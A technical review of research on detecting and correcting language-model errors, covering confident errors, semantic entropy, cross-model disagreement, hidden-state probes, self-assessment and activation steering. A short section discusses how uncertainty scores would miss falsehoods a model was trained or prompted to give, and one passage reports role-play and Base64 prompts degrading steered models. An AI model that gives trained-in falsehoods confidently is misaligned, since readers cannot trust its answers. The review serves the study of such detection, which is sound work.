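*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* counts an error as certain if it would get past the best available filter, so the word may overstate the model's confidence in some cases. In one test of Mistral, the threshold for first-token probability was only 0.5. Instruction tuning raised the probabilities of wrong answers. About 20% of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned model's had one of at least 0.9. The researchers refitted the threshold for each model, which hides some of this change. A filter that kept the base model's threshold would let many more of the tuned model's errors through.

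The percentages in the table are also shares of a small group. Out of 100 TriviaQA questions, Mistral knew about 65 and got all six answers wrong on about 32. Realistic prompts made it fail on about 3 of the 65, including roughly 0.6 that it answered with certainty, judging by first-token probability. Errors made with certainty on known questions therefore make up less than 2% of all its errors. The same rough calculation for Natural Questions gives just under 2%. The researchers left out false answers that a model gives with certainty because it has never learned the true one, and those could be much more common.

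Chance alone can't explain why some errors pass the certainty threshold. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* compared the high-certainty errors that a model made under two different prompts. The questions with such errors under both prompts were 7–36% of those with such errors under either, compared with 2–13% for random groups of errors of the same size. This overlap doesn't prove that high-certainty errors have a cause of their own, because a model that gives an answer with high certainty under one prompt will probably do the same under another.

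The same figures suggest that a system could catch some of these errors by asking the question in several different ways. If the two prompts produced about the same number of high-certainty errors, an overlap of 36% means that about half of those made under one prompt were also made under the other. On the rest, the model became either right or less certain when the prompt changed, so rewording the question might expose them. It would not expose a misconception that the model repeats under every wording.

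In both studies, filters based on uncertainty missed a substantial share of the confident errors. This is partly true by definition, because the studies selected those errors by their low uncertainty scores. But measures that weren't used in the selection, such as the diversity of sampled answers, also missed many of the same errors. In *HACK*, uncertainty-based filters did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones, while probes did about equally well on both.

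### Falsehoods a model has been trained or told to give

Uncertainty scores should also miss a lie that a model has been trained or prompted to tell. If a developer trains a model to name Sydney as the capital of Australia, the training raises the probability of "Sydney". Once that probability is close to 1, nearly every sample gives that answer, even if the model would name Canberra in another context. A prompt that tells the model to name Sydney should have much the same effect. This conclusion follows from how the scores work, not from an experiment.

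A lie may have high semantic entropy when the model can choose among several false answers. Suppose a prompt tells the model to name any city except Canberra as Australia's capital, and it divides its probability evenly among four cities. The semantic entropy is then 1.39 nats, and a filter would probably flag the answer. If a user instead asks whether Sydney is the capital, "yes" is the only false answer, and the model can give it every time, which would make the entropy zero.

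### True answers that look uncertain

A model's uncertainty can also be high when all its likely answers are correct. A model that divides its probability evenly between two different correct answers has a semantic entropy of 0.69 nats, the same as one that divides it evenly between Canberra and Sydney.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the example of a question about how many levels the video game Pac-Man has. One valid answer is 256, the total, and another is 21, the number of levels before the game stops getting harder. A predictor that used only semantic entropy gave the model's answer a 73.8% chance of being wrong, although the answer was right. They also cite a proof by Tomov and colleagues (2025) that consistency scores are guaranteed to track missing knowledge only when the question is unambiguous.

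Such questions are common outside quizzes. AmbigQA, which introduced a dataset based on questions from Natural Questions, found that more than half of them were ambiguous. For example, the most common rock in the Earth's crust is granite if the question is about the continents, but not if it is about the ocean floor.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried to reduce these false alarms by training two error predictors, one on ambiguous questions and the other on unambiguous ones. For each question, the system either uses a label to choose between the predictors or weights them using a classifier's estimate of the probability that the question is ambiguous. The table gives the PRR for Qwen3 14B.

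| Questions | Score | No ambiguity information | Ambiguity label | Predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA | CoCoA | 0.538 | 0.553 | 0.553 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA | CoCoA | 0.753 | 0.752 | 0.773 |

Predicted ambiguity did better than the labels, which is odd because the classifier was not very accurate. Its AUROC for detecting ambiguity was about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label. A simpler explanation is that the classifier's predictions also carried information about errors, because its inputs included uncertainty scores. On TriviaQA, the PRR of one of the weaker scores in the study rose from 0.204 to 0.568 with predicted ambiguity but fell to 0.196 with the labels. The results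 with the labels are therefore the safer guide to the effect of ambiguity itself, and they show a modest gain for semantic entropy and almost none for CoCoA.

Some flagged answers to ambiguous questions are wrong. Qwen3 14B got 67.5% of the ambiguous TriviaQA questions right, compared with 75.9% of the others, even though the researchers accepted any of the listed answers. Ignoring high uncertainty whenever a question looks ambiguous would miss some of these errors. A chatbot could instead ask the user which meaning they meant.

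### How many errors are confident

No single figure exists for the share of errors that are confident, because researchers have measured different things. The 9–43% range in *HACK* covers only errors on questions that the model could answer. Results from Ma and colleagues give the error rate among answers on which all the samples agree, which are the answers that a consistency score rates as safest. For Qwen3 8B, a model from 2025, 44% of these answers were wrong on a set of Chinese factual questions and 25% on TriviaQA. For a 21-billion-parameter ERNIE model from Baidu, the figures were 23% and 14%.

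To turn such a figure into a share of all errors, we need to know how often the samples agree. Suppose they agree on 600 of 1,000 questions, and a quarter of those answers and half of the other 400 are wrong. The model then makes 350 errors, and 150 of them, or 43%, are confident.

The share of errors that a model repeats in every sample probably grows as models improve. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), errors that varied between samples became much less frequent in larger models, while repeated errors stayed about as frequent or increased. If a small model makes 300 varying errors and 100 repeated ones, and a larger model makes 100 of each, the total falls by half but the repeated share rises from 25% to 50%. All four types of detection method that the study tested had trouble with repeated errors. But different models often repeat different errors, so a second model can help find them.

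*HACK* reports a similar result. The largest model it tested, Gemma 2 27B, was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more certain. None of these percentages comes from a leading model of 2026.

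## Other signals: second models, hidden states and self-assessment

When a model repeats an error in every sample, detecting it requires information from outside those samples, such as another model's answers, the model's own hidden states, or its response to a separate question about the answer.

| Signal | Access | Labelled answers | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between models | Text from several models | None | Answers from at least one other model |
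| Semantic Energy | Logits | None | Several samples, grouped by meaning |
| Distances between hidden states | Hidden states at every layer | A few hundred or more | 5–8% on top of writing the answer |
| Probes and similar estimators | Hidden states | Hundreds or thousands | Little, once trained |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | None | One short extra run of the model |
| Stated confidence | Text only | None | A few extra tokens |

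*Hidden states* are the lists of numbers that a model passes from one layer to the next at each token. Only someone who runs the model can read them.

### Disagreement between models

Two models trained by different companies may both be sure of an answer and still contradict each other. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, base a score on this. They sample a few answers from the model under test and from m other models, and compute

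total uncertainty = 1 − (1/m) × Σᵢ (average similarity between this model's answers and model i's answers)

Suppose a model always answers Sydney. Of four other models, three always answer Canberra and one always answers Sydney. If matching answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers have a similarity of 0, the total uncertainty of the first model's answer is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, although its own samples agree perfectly. For each model that answers Canberra, the total uncertainty is 1 − 2/4 = 0.50.

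Hamidieh and colleagues present total uncertainty as the sum of two parts, the model's disagreement with itself (the degree score) and its extra disagreement with other models. But they calculate the second part by subtracting the degree score from total uncertainty, so the degree score cancels out when the two parts are added. Variation among the model's own answers still affects the total, because stray answers rarely match other models' answers.

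They tested five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on 100 prompts from each of ten datasets. To keep the comparison fair, they computed each score from ten answers, all from one model for the degree score and two from each of the five models for total uncertainty. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five models.

| Dataset | Ten answers from one model | Two answers from each of five models |
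|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.582 | 0.733 |
| CoQA | 0.659 | 0.800 |
| NQ-open | 0.676 | 0.727 |
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.817 |
| GSM8K | 0.617 | 0.651 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.533 | 0.557 |

The CoQA result is weak evidence because the models got 93–97% of the questions right, so each AUROC depends on only three to seven errors. HotpotQA provides better evidence, with 29 to 42 errors per model.

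The advantage of adding other models over drawing more samples from one is clearest on TriviaQA. In a separate run, increasing the samples from one model from 5 to 20 raised the average AUROC from 0.74 to 0.77, while a single answer from each of the five models gave 0.89. The gain from using five models was about 0.12 in that run, with ten answers in total, but only 0.04 in the table, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The similarity measure may be part of the problem. The main tests compared embeddings, which can rate contradictory answers as similar. With an entailment model, the average for total uncertainty on TriviaQA rose from 0.817 to 0.857, while the degree score hardly changed.

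The most relevant test for errors on which a model's samples agree used only the 5% of answers, pooled over the datasets, on which a single model's samples disagreed least. Among these, wrong answers had significantly more extra disagreement with other models than right ones. Hamidieh and colleagues found the same pattern within each dataset among the most self-consistent third of answers. This check was needed because pooling alone could have produced the difference if some datasets have both more errors and more varied wording. The test compares the distributions of extra disagreement for wrong and right answers, so it doesn't measure how many confident errors a given threshold would catch.

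*Verify When Uncertain* (2025) uses a second model only when self-consistency is in a middle range, and accepts answers on which the samples agree. But Hamidieh and colleagues found that comparing models helps most with those answers, and that the advantage of doing so shrinks as a model's own answers become more varied.

Filtering improved accuracy less than the AUROC might suggest. Withholding the most doubtful fifth of HotpotQA answers raised accuracy from 63.4% to 69.2% with total uncertainty and to 66.2% with the degree score. The corresponding figures on TriviaQA were 70.2% and 69.0%. Stricter filters must have helped more on HotpotQA, because the error rate averaged over all coverage levels fell from 30% to 21%. On TruthfulQA, withholding a fifth of the answers by total uncertainty slightly lowered accuracy, from 74.2% to 73.0%.

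Models that learned from similar text may well share the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests. If all five models answer Sydney, total uncertainty is zero. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that shared training data can hide errors in this way, but they attribute the weak result on TruthfulQA to its many valid answers, and both explanations could be true.

Comparing a model's answers with those of other models can also make correct answers look doubtful. Llama 3.1 was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, and the comparison lowered its AUROC there from 0.727 to 0.626, probably because weaker models contradicted its correct solutions. Extra disagreement predicted errors better on datasets where the models tended to get the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72). Weaker models can still help detect a stronger model's errors. On TriviaQA, comparing Qwen2.5-32B with models of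 7 to 9 billion parameters detected its errors better than its own samples did.

The method also improved on the degree score for two commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still only a little above chance.

Generating ten answers on one graphics processor takes longer with five models than with one, because the processor has to load each model in turn. On TriviaQA, it took 392 seconds with five models and 244 with one. With five processors working in parallel, the time for five models fell to 78 seconds.

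Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, propose a similar score for a whole group of models. They add the models' average semantic entropy to a measure of how far each model's distribution over meanings is from the group's average distribution:

collaborative entropy = average semantic entropy + Σᵢ wᵢ × KL(distribution of model i ‖ average distribution)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and the weights wᵢ add up to one. If the weights are equal, the formula simplifies to the semantic entropy of all the models' answers pooled together. One model that always answers Sydney and two that always answer Canberra have an average semantic entropy of 0 but a collaborative entropy of 0.64 nats. Collaborative entropy is a single value for the whole group, so unlike total uncertainty it doesn't show which model disagrees with the others.

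Sun and colleagues prove that collaborative entropy is zero exactly when every model puts all its probability on the same meaning. They call this the ideal state, but the score is also zero when that shared meaning is false. On 200 TriviaQA questions, collaborative entropy reached an AUROC of 0.772 with three models, compared with 0.687 for average semantic entropy. With two models, the figures were 0.683 and 0.670. Using collaborative entropy as a filter brought no gain in accuracy, but the accuracy figures look unreliable. With three models, 37.5% of all answers were right, so removing 5% of them could raise accuracy to at most 39.5%, yet the reported figure is 43.7%.

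### Semantic Energy

Semantic Energy, the logit-based score from the previous section, tries to detect repeated errors without a second model. For a group of answers with the same meaning, taken from n samples, Ma and colleagues define it as

energy = −(1/n) × Σ (average logit of the answer's tokens), summed over the answers in the group

Low energy means low uncertainty, and energy falls as agreement or the logits increase. If the tokens in every answer have an average logit of 20, a group with one of five samples scores −4, a group with three scores −12, and a group with all five scores −20. Another question on which all samples agree might score −15 because its average logit is only 15. Semantic entropy would be zero for both questions with full agreement.

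Ma and colleagues found only a weak signal on questions where all the samples agreed. Over all questions, Semantic Energy had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.70 to 0.77 for semantic entropy. The improvement may not come from the logits, because Semantic Energy also differs from semantic entropy in scoring individual answers.

A little algebra shows what the logits add. A token's logit equals the logarithm of its probability plus log Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits at that position. If all the samples agree,

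energy = average (−log p per token) − average log Z

The −log p term is the ordinary per-token score, so only log Z is new, and comparing Semantic Energy with perplexity would show whether log Z helps. There is no strong reason to expect log Z to track what a model knows, since adding the same amount to every logit changes Z but not the training loss. Ma and colleagues concede that the usual training loss doesn't force logits to behave like energies, and that any such behaviour comes from how developers initialise and regularise models. A threshold chosen for one model therefore has no clear meaning for another.

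### Distances between hidden states

Earlier tests found that unsupervised density scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance of an answer from a reference set, were among the worst at detecting errors. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, obtained much better results from the same distance by measuring it for each token and adding labels. The procedure has five steps:

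1. Have the model answer a set of training questions, and grade the answers.
2. Keep the hidden states of the tokens in the good answers. At each layer, compute their average and how they spread in each direction.
3. For a new answer, compute each token's Mahalanobis distance from that average, and take the mean over the tokens. This gives one number per layer.
4. Compress these numbers into ten combinations that preserve most of their variation, and add the probability of the answer.
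5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the answer's quality from these inputs, using graded answers that played no part in the second step.

A variant subtracts the token's distance to a set of background texts, so that a token doesn't count as doubtful just because it is unusual in general. The table gives the PRR for this variant with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Dataset | Sequence probability | Degree score | Distances and regression | The same, with sequence probability |
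|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.714 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| CoQA | 0.450 | 0.420 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.156 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| GSM8K | 0.380 | 0.357 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

The distances helped greatly on multiple choice and maths but hardly at all on TriviaQA, where sequence probability accounted for nearly all of the performance. In the same study, distances based on one averaged hidden state per answer had a PRR near or below zero on most datasets.

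The labels improve the method in two ways. They keep the hidden states of wrong answers out of the reference set, so the distance measures how far an answer is from typical *correct* answers rather than typical answers in general. On TruthfulQA and MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, this selection alone raised the PRR by 0.2–0.3. The regression also learns from the labels which layers matter and whether a large distance suggests a correct or a wrong answer, whereas an unsupervised score is based on the assumption that unusual answers are wrong.

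The regression's performance depends on the questions it was trained on. Vazhentsev and colleagues repeated the test on seven measures of quality from five datasets, each time training only on the other datasets. The version that includes sequence probability fell from 0.353 to 0.122 on TruthfulQA, well below sequence probability alone. On MMLU it fell from 0.816 to 0.681, still far above sequence probability alone. A hybrid that combines the two scores after the regression did better, with 0.283 on TruthfulQA and 0.770 on MMLU. It had the best average rank in this test, followed by sequence probability.

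On most datasets, fitting the method to 200–500 graded answers worked almost as well as using several thousand. Once fitted, it adds 5–8% to the model's answering time, whereas the sampling methods in the comparison added 315–700%. The tests cover errors of all kinds, so they don't show how many of the caught errors the model would have repeated in every sample.

### Where in the network uncertainty can be read

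Other estimators learn directly from hidden states, without computing distances. *ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested five trained estimators on HotpotQA questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered after writing out its reasoning. They reached AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.76, while token-probability scores stayed between 0.47 and 0.53. The trained estimators fell to between 0.60 and 0.66 on two of the three datasets they hadn't seen in training. The paper's own estimator, also called ChainUQ, was only 0.01 ahead of SAPLMA, a simple probe from 2023, on HotpotQA. A 24-billion-parameter model supplied the labels, and ChainUQ's final calibration step also uses that model's verdicts on the reasoning, so ChainUQ needs more computation than a probe.

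Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, compare the places where a method can read uncertainty. They distinguish four:

- the updates that single components, such as attention heads, add to the hidden state;
- the hidden state, which is the sum of those updates;
- the token probabilities, which the model computes from the hidden state;
- the meanings of the answers, which come from grouping the texts that those probabilities produce.

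Each item depends on the one above it, so moving down the list can lose information but never add any. Different hidden states can produce the same probabilities, and different sentences can have the same meaning. In principle, a hidden state can therefore contain a sign of a false answer that is missing from the answers themselves, though a probe may not be able to find it.

To measure this, Liang and colleagues trained probes to predict whether an answer was right. They started with information about meaning from 20 samples and added the other kinds one at a time. The table gives the AUROC for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions.

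| Information available to the probe | Qwen, TriviaQA | Qwen, PopQA | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of the answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.882 | 0.893 |
| Plus token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.899 |
| Plus hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.899 | 0.907 |
| Plus updates by single components | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.900 | 0.913 |

When 20 samples are available, adding the hidden states helps little for Llama and more for Qwen. On MMLU, the four rows are nearly identical for both models. Much of the information in the hidden states is also in the output. Liang and colleagues isolated the part of the hidden state that least influences the next token. It predicted correctness well alone but added almost nothing to the rest.

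Averages over all questions can hide how well a method detects confident errors, so they repeated the test for Qwen with progressively higher cut-offs for token probability. On the two sets of factual questions, hidden states helped most with confident errors. But probes at all four places did worse as confidence rose. Part of that fall probably comes from their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, because its chance level drops as errors become rarer. They also defined confidence by token probability, not by agreement between samples, although the two often go together.

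This agrees with *HACK*, which found that probes did about as well on confident errors as on other errors, and with the high AUROCs of probes on TruthfulQA. Hidden states are therefore the best-supported signal for errors that a single model repeats, provided the developer has labelled answers to similar questions.

### Asking the model about its own answer

*P(True)* needs no labels or second model. The software shows the model the question and its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability the model gives "True". The uncertainty score is 1 minus that probability. If the interface returns only text, the software can ask several times and count the "True" replies.

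P(True) could in principle detect an error that appears in every sample, because it uses a different prompt. A model might answer "Sydney" every time it is asked for Australia's capital, yet give "True" a probability of only 0.3 when asked to check that answer. But if the model has learned that Sydney is the capital, it will probably give "True" a high probability.

Results vary more for P(True) than for almost any other score:

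- For Mistral 7B, Hamidieh and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.486 over eight datasets, the lowest of the 16 scores they compared. On GSM8K it was 0.371, which means that the model tended to rate its wrong solutions as more likely to be true than its right ones.
- On single claims written by an earlier Mistral 7B, Vazhentsev and colleagues measured 0.638, compared with 0.716 for claim-conditioned probability and 0.750 for their hybrid method.
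- Sun and colleagues tested the reverse, the probability that an answer is false. Averaged over three models, it reached 0.540 on TriviaQA.
- The larger Qwen2.5-32B did far better in the tests by Cao and colleagues, where P(True) beat the degree score without any extra samples.

Size may explain some of the difference, but Qwen2 7B also did well in the tests by Cho and colleagues, except on misconceptions. Those tests supplied the answers to be judged, which makes them easier than checking a model's own repeated mistakes, because a model can easily reject a wrong answer it would never have given. None of these studies reports how P(True) performs when all the samples agree, and the TruthfulQA result gives little reason to expect it to catch shared myths.

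*Stated confidence* is simpler still. The user asks the model how sure it is, perhaps as a percentage, and uses its number as the score. This method works with any chatbot, but many answers can get the same round number, which makes them impossible to rank against each other.

There is little recent evidence on the confidence that models state without being specially trained to do so. Hamidieh and colleagues tested it only in combination with a self-consistency score, again for Mistral 7B. Adding stated confidence raised the AUROC from 0.673 to 0.731 on TriviaQA but lowered it from 0.711 to 0.510 on HotpotQA. The average over eight datasets fell from 0.615 to 0.584. A developer would have needed labelled answers to know on which questions to use stated confidence.

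## Steering a model's activations towards true answers

If a model's hidden states contain a sign that an answer is false, a developer could try to use it to change the answer instead of flagging it. *Steering* changes the model's activations while it writes, without changing its weights. Developers hope that moving the activations along a direction that separates true answers from false ones will also make the model produce true answers.

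### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, proposed the method that most later studies use for comparison. It acts on *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads respond differently to true and false statements, and the method uses them as follows:

1. Collect questions with answers labelled true or false. Run the model over them and record the output of every head.
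2. For each head, train a probe to predict the label from that head's output.
3. Keep the few heads whose probes do best on answers they weren't trained on.
4. For each of these heads, subtract the average output on false answers from the average output on true ones. The difference is the direction of the push.
5. While the model writes, add a multiple of the direction to the head's output at every token:

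new output = old output + strength × direction

Suppose a head outputs two numbers, which average (3, 1) on true answers and (1, 1) on false ones. The direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 0). Steering with a strength of 0.5 adds half of this, so an output of (1.2, 0.8) becomes (2.2, 0.8), and the later layers compute the next token from the shifted numbers.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the method raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, from 32.5% to 65.1%. According to Li and colleagues, it needs only a few hundred labelled examples and little computation. Steering more strongly makes the answers more truthful but less helpful, so developers have to balance the two.

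In later tests, the benefit depended heavily on the model. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, tested the method on multiple-choice questions about hallucination. Accuracy rose from 58% to 88% for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 58% to 70% for the 13B version. It rose only from 72% to 78% for Gemma 7B and stayed at 52% for Qwen2.5 7B. All these figures are multiples of 2%, which suggests a test of about 50 questions, so Gemma 7B may have gained only three correct answers.

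Ding and colleagues chose one steering strength for each method and kept it fixed while changing the prompts. Asking the model to play a role lowered Llama 2 7B's average probability for the right option from 0.83 to 0.68. Writing the questions in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, lowered it to 0.48. The role-play result is more informative, because a small model can barely read Base64 with or without steering. In a related test of steering models to refuse requests, inference-time intervention also reduced general ability too much to pass the benchmark's threshold in all four models.

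### Newer designs

Inference-time intervention computes each head's direction separately, as if the rest of the network stayed the same. But a push in an early layer changes the activations that later layers receive, so the later pushes may no longer suit them. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, avoid this by training the changes in all layers together. Their method, LinEAS, multiplies each activation by one learned number and adds another. Training adjusts these numbers until the activations on unwanted texts have nearly the same distribution as those on wanted texts.

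With 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, LinEAS reduced the toxicity of text from Gemma 2 2B by a factor of 5.5. Truth is probably a harder target because it depends on the question: "Canberra" can be a true answer to one and a false answer to another, while an insult is toxic in almost any context. The result supports training the changes to activations together, but it isn't evidence that they make answers more truthful.

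*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) describes a method that aims at correct answers, though only on multiple-choice questions. The model reads the question once with each option, and a small network uses the hidden states to predict the gap between the option's probability, p, and what it should be. The gap is 1 − p for the right option and −p for a wrong one. CORAL shifts the predicted gaps so that they sum to zero, adds them to the probabilities, and picks the option with the highest result.

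| Option | Model's probability | True gap | Predicted gap | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Sydney | 0.45 | −0.45 | −0.15 | 0.30 |
| Melbourne | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Perth | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

In this invented example, the predictions are much smaller than the true gaps but still move Canberra into first place. Miao and colleagues call this steering, but CORAL only reads the activations and changes the probabilities afterwards, which is closer to using a probe to choose among answers.

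The tests of CORAL used three chat models of about 7 billion parameters each. One network was trained on 10,000 questions from CommonsenseQA and RACE (a reading-comprehension dataset), and another on 8,400 MMLU questions. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models.

| Questions | Same source as the training questions? | Before | With CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Yes | 58.5% | 73.0% |
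| MMLU | Yes | 61.8% | 64.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | Yes | 76.3% | 77.2% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | No | 49.4% | 63.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | No | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | No | 78.4% | 81.9% |
| Math-MC | No | 47.2% | 49.1% |

The paper's headline gain of 10% on the first three sets is relative to the original accuracy. The average gain is 5.9 percentage points, most of it from RACE. The gains on OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge are more impressive, because the network had seen no questions from either. But the set-up suggests that the original probabilities depend on how likely the model was to write each option's text. If so, they are too low for correct options with unusual wording, and CORAL may partly be correcting for that. CORAL also improved calibration. For Mistral 7B on MMLU, the average difference between confidence and accuracy fell from 18.5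 to 3.3 percentage points.

The paper also reports that inference-time intervention lowered accuracy, but these figures look unreliable. On each benchmark, the ratio of steered to unsteered accuracy is the same for all three models: 96.2% on MMLU, 91.6% on HellaSwag and 61.4% on Math-MC. Separate experiments on three models would hardly ever produce such constant ratios.

### A test that corrected no errors

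A probe can predict errors from a feature that has no influence on what the model writes. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether the direction used to detect wrong answers can also be used to correct them. They asked seven models the same 500 TriviaQA questions and trained probes to predict which answers were wrong. They computed the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, and added a multiple of it to the model's activations at the probe's best layer, just before the model wrote its first token. They tried six multiples, three positive and three negative.

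| Model | Parameters | Answers right | AUROC of probe | AUROC of answer probability | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0% |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 | 0% |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0% |
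| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0% |

Answer probability, corrected for length, detected errors better than the probe in the five larger models, even though each of the probe's scores is the best from five token positions. The largest gaps in the table are 0.101 and 0.081, but the paper's introduction gives 0.157 and 0.087 for the same two models. The 0.157 matches the gap for a probe that reads only the last of the five positions. Unlike answer probability, the probe can flag a question before the model writes anything, but for Qwen its AUROC at that point was only 0.630.

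The 0% correction rate is harder to interpret. Qwen got about 180 questions wrong, so testing six steering strengths gave more than 1,000 chances for a changed answer to be right by luck. Roy and colleagues also repeated the test with random sampling and again report no corrections, although sampling alone usually corrects a few wrong answers. The steering may have been too weak to change the text. They don't report how many answers changed or how many right answers became wrong, which would show whether it was.

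The experiment steered activations at one layer at a time (the probe's best layer, then the last) and at one token position, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Inference-time intervention shifts the activations of many attention heads at every token, so the experiment doesn't show that this method would fail on the same questions.

### Recognising an invented name without refusing

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The model should have said that these things don't exist, but it made up an answer about 70% of the time. Yet a probe on its hidden states separated 50 such questions from 50 about real things with an AUROC of 1.000 from the fifth layer on.

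Pushing the activations along the difference between the two averages made the model refuse *less* often. The researchers then built a second detection direction from the model's output weights, which contain a vector for every token. They subtracted the average vector of confident opening words, such as "The", from that of cautious ones, such as "Unfortunately". Pushing the activations along this direction reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%.

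Galeone and colleagues built a refusal direction in the same way, using words such as "cannot", and measured its angle to the second detection direction. The cosine of that angle was 0.12, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle, and it stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models. They interpret this as a stable sign that detection and control are separate, but the choice of words may explain these values instead. Both directions raise "I" and lower "The", while "It" goes up in one and down in the other. If the vectors for different words were otherwise unrelated and equally long, these three shared words alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

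The researchers next turned the detection direction 15° towards the refusal direction and tested it on new questions:

| Questions | Desired response | No steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with obviously invented names | Refusal | 40% | 73% |
| 30 with plausible invented details | Refusal | 13% | 60% |
| 25 about well-known facts | Right answer | 100% | 100% |
| 20 about obscure facts | Right answer | 100% | 95% |
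| 10 about real names that sound invented | Right answer | 60% | 60% |

Steering caused only one wrongful refusal in 55 real questions, but the test didn't include the unrotated direction, so it can't show that the rotation helped. In a preliminary trial with 20 invented names, the model refused 12 without steering, 17 with the unrotated direction and 18 with the rotated one. Success here also means declining to answer, which a filter could achieve by withholding the answer to every question that the probe flags.

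### Why the results differ

These studies test steering on different tasks. Inference-time intervention uses the same direction for every question, so the direction can't contain "Canberra" for one and "Wellington" for another. It can only change how the model uses what it has already stored. On a TruthfulQA question, the model may well have learned both the myth and the correction, and steering can favour the correction. In multiple choice, the right answer is in the prompt. But if a model has never learned a piece of trivia, steering it towards truth in general can't supply the missing fact.

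The steering results in *HACK* support this explanation, because the vector corrected a larger share of errors on questions the model could otherwise answer than on questions it had got wrong every time. It still corrected a few of the latter errors, so missing knowledge can't fully explain the result of Roy and colleagues, who also steered at fewer places. A fair test would apply both methods to the same models and questions, and count how many right answers each one turns wrong.

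### Steering by uncertainty

An uncertainty score can also provide the direction of the push. USteer, from Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, needs no labelled answers to compute it and finds a new direction at every token. At each of the last few layers before the final one, the software does the following:

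1. Apply the model's final output step to the hidden state early, to find the token that this layer already favours.
2. Measure how closely the hidden state, z, points towards that token's output vector, w:

confidence = (w · z)² / |z|²

3. Find the small change in the hidden state that would raise this confidence fastest, and take one step of length α in that direction.

The step strengthens whichever answer a layer already slightly favours, even if that is "Sydney" rather than "Canberra". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may reinforce confident errors. It can help only if the tokens these layers favour tend to lead to right answers.

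USteer was tested on four sets of reasoning questions, including StrategyQA (yes/no questions that take several steps) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra). Each model wrote out its reasoning, generating the most probable token at each step.

| Model | Method | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | No steering | 50.9% | 58.5% | 34.2% | 37.8% | 12.5 |
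| Llama 3.2 1B | Inference-time intervention | 54.5% | 59.4% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | USteer | 54.1% | 63.3% | 36.2% | 39.4% | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | No steering | 77.7% | 68.6% | 79.9% | 54.7% | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Inference-time intervention | 77.7% | 68.1% | 80.9% | 57.1% | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | USteer | 79.2% | 70.7% | 81.0% | 55.1% | 22.8 |

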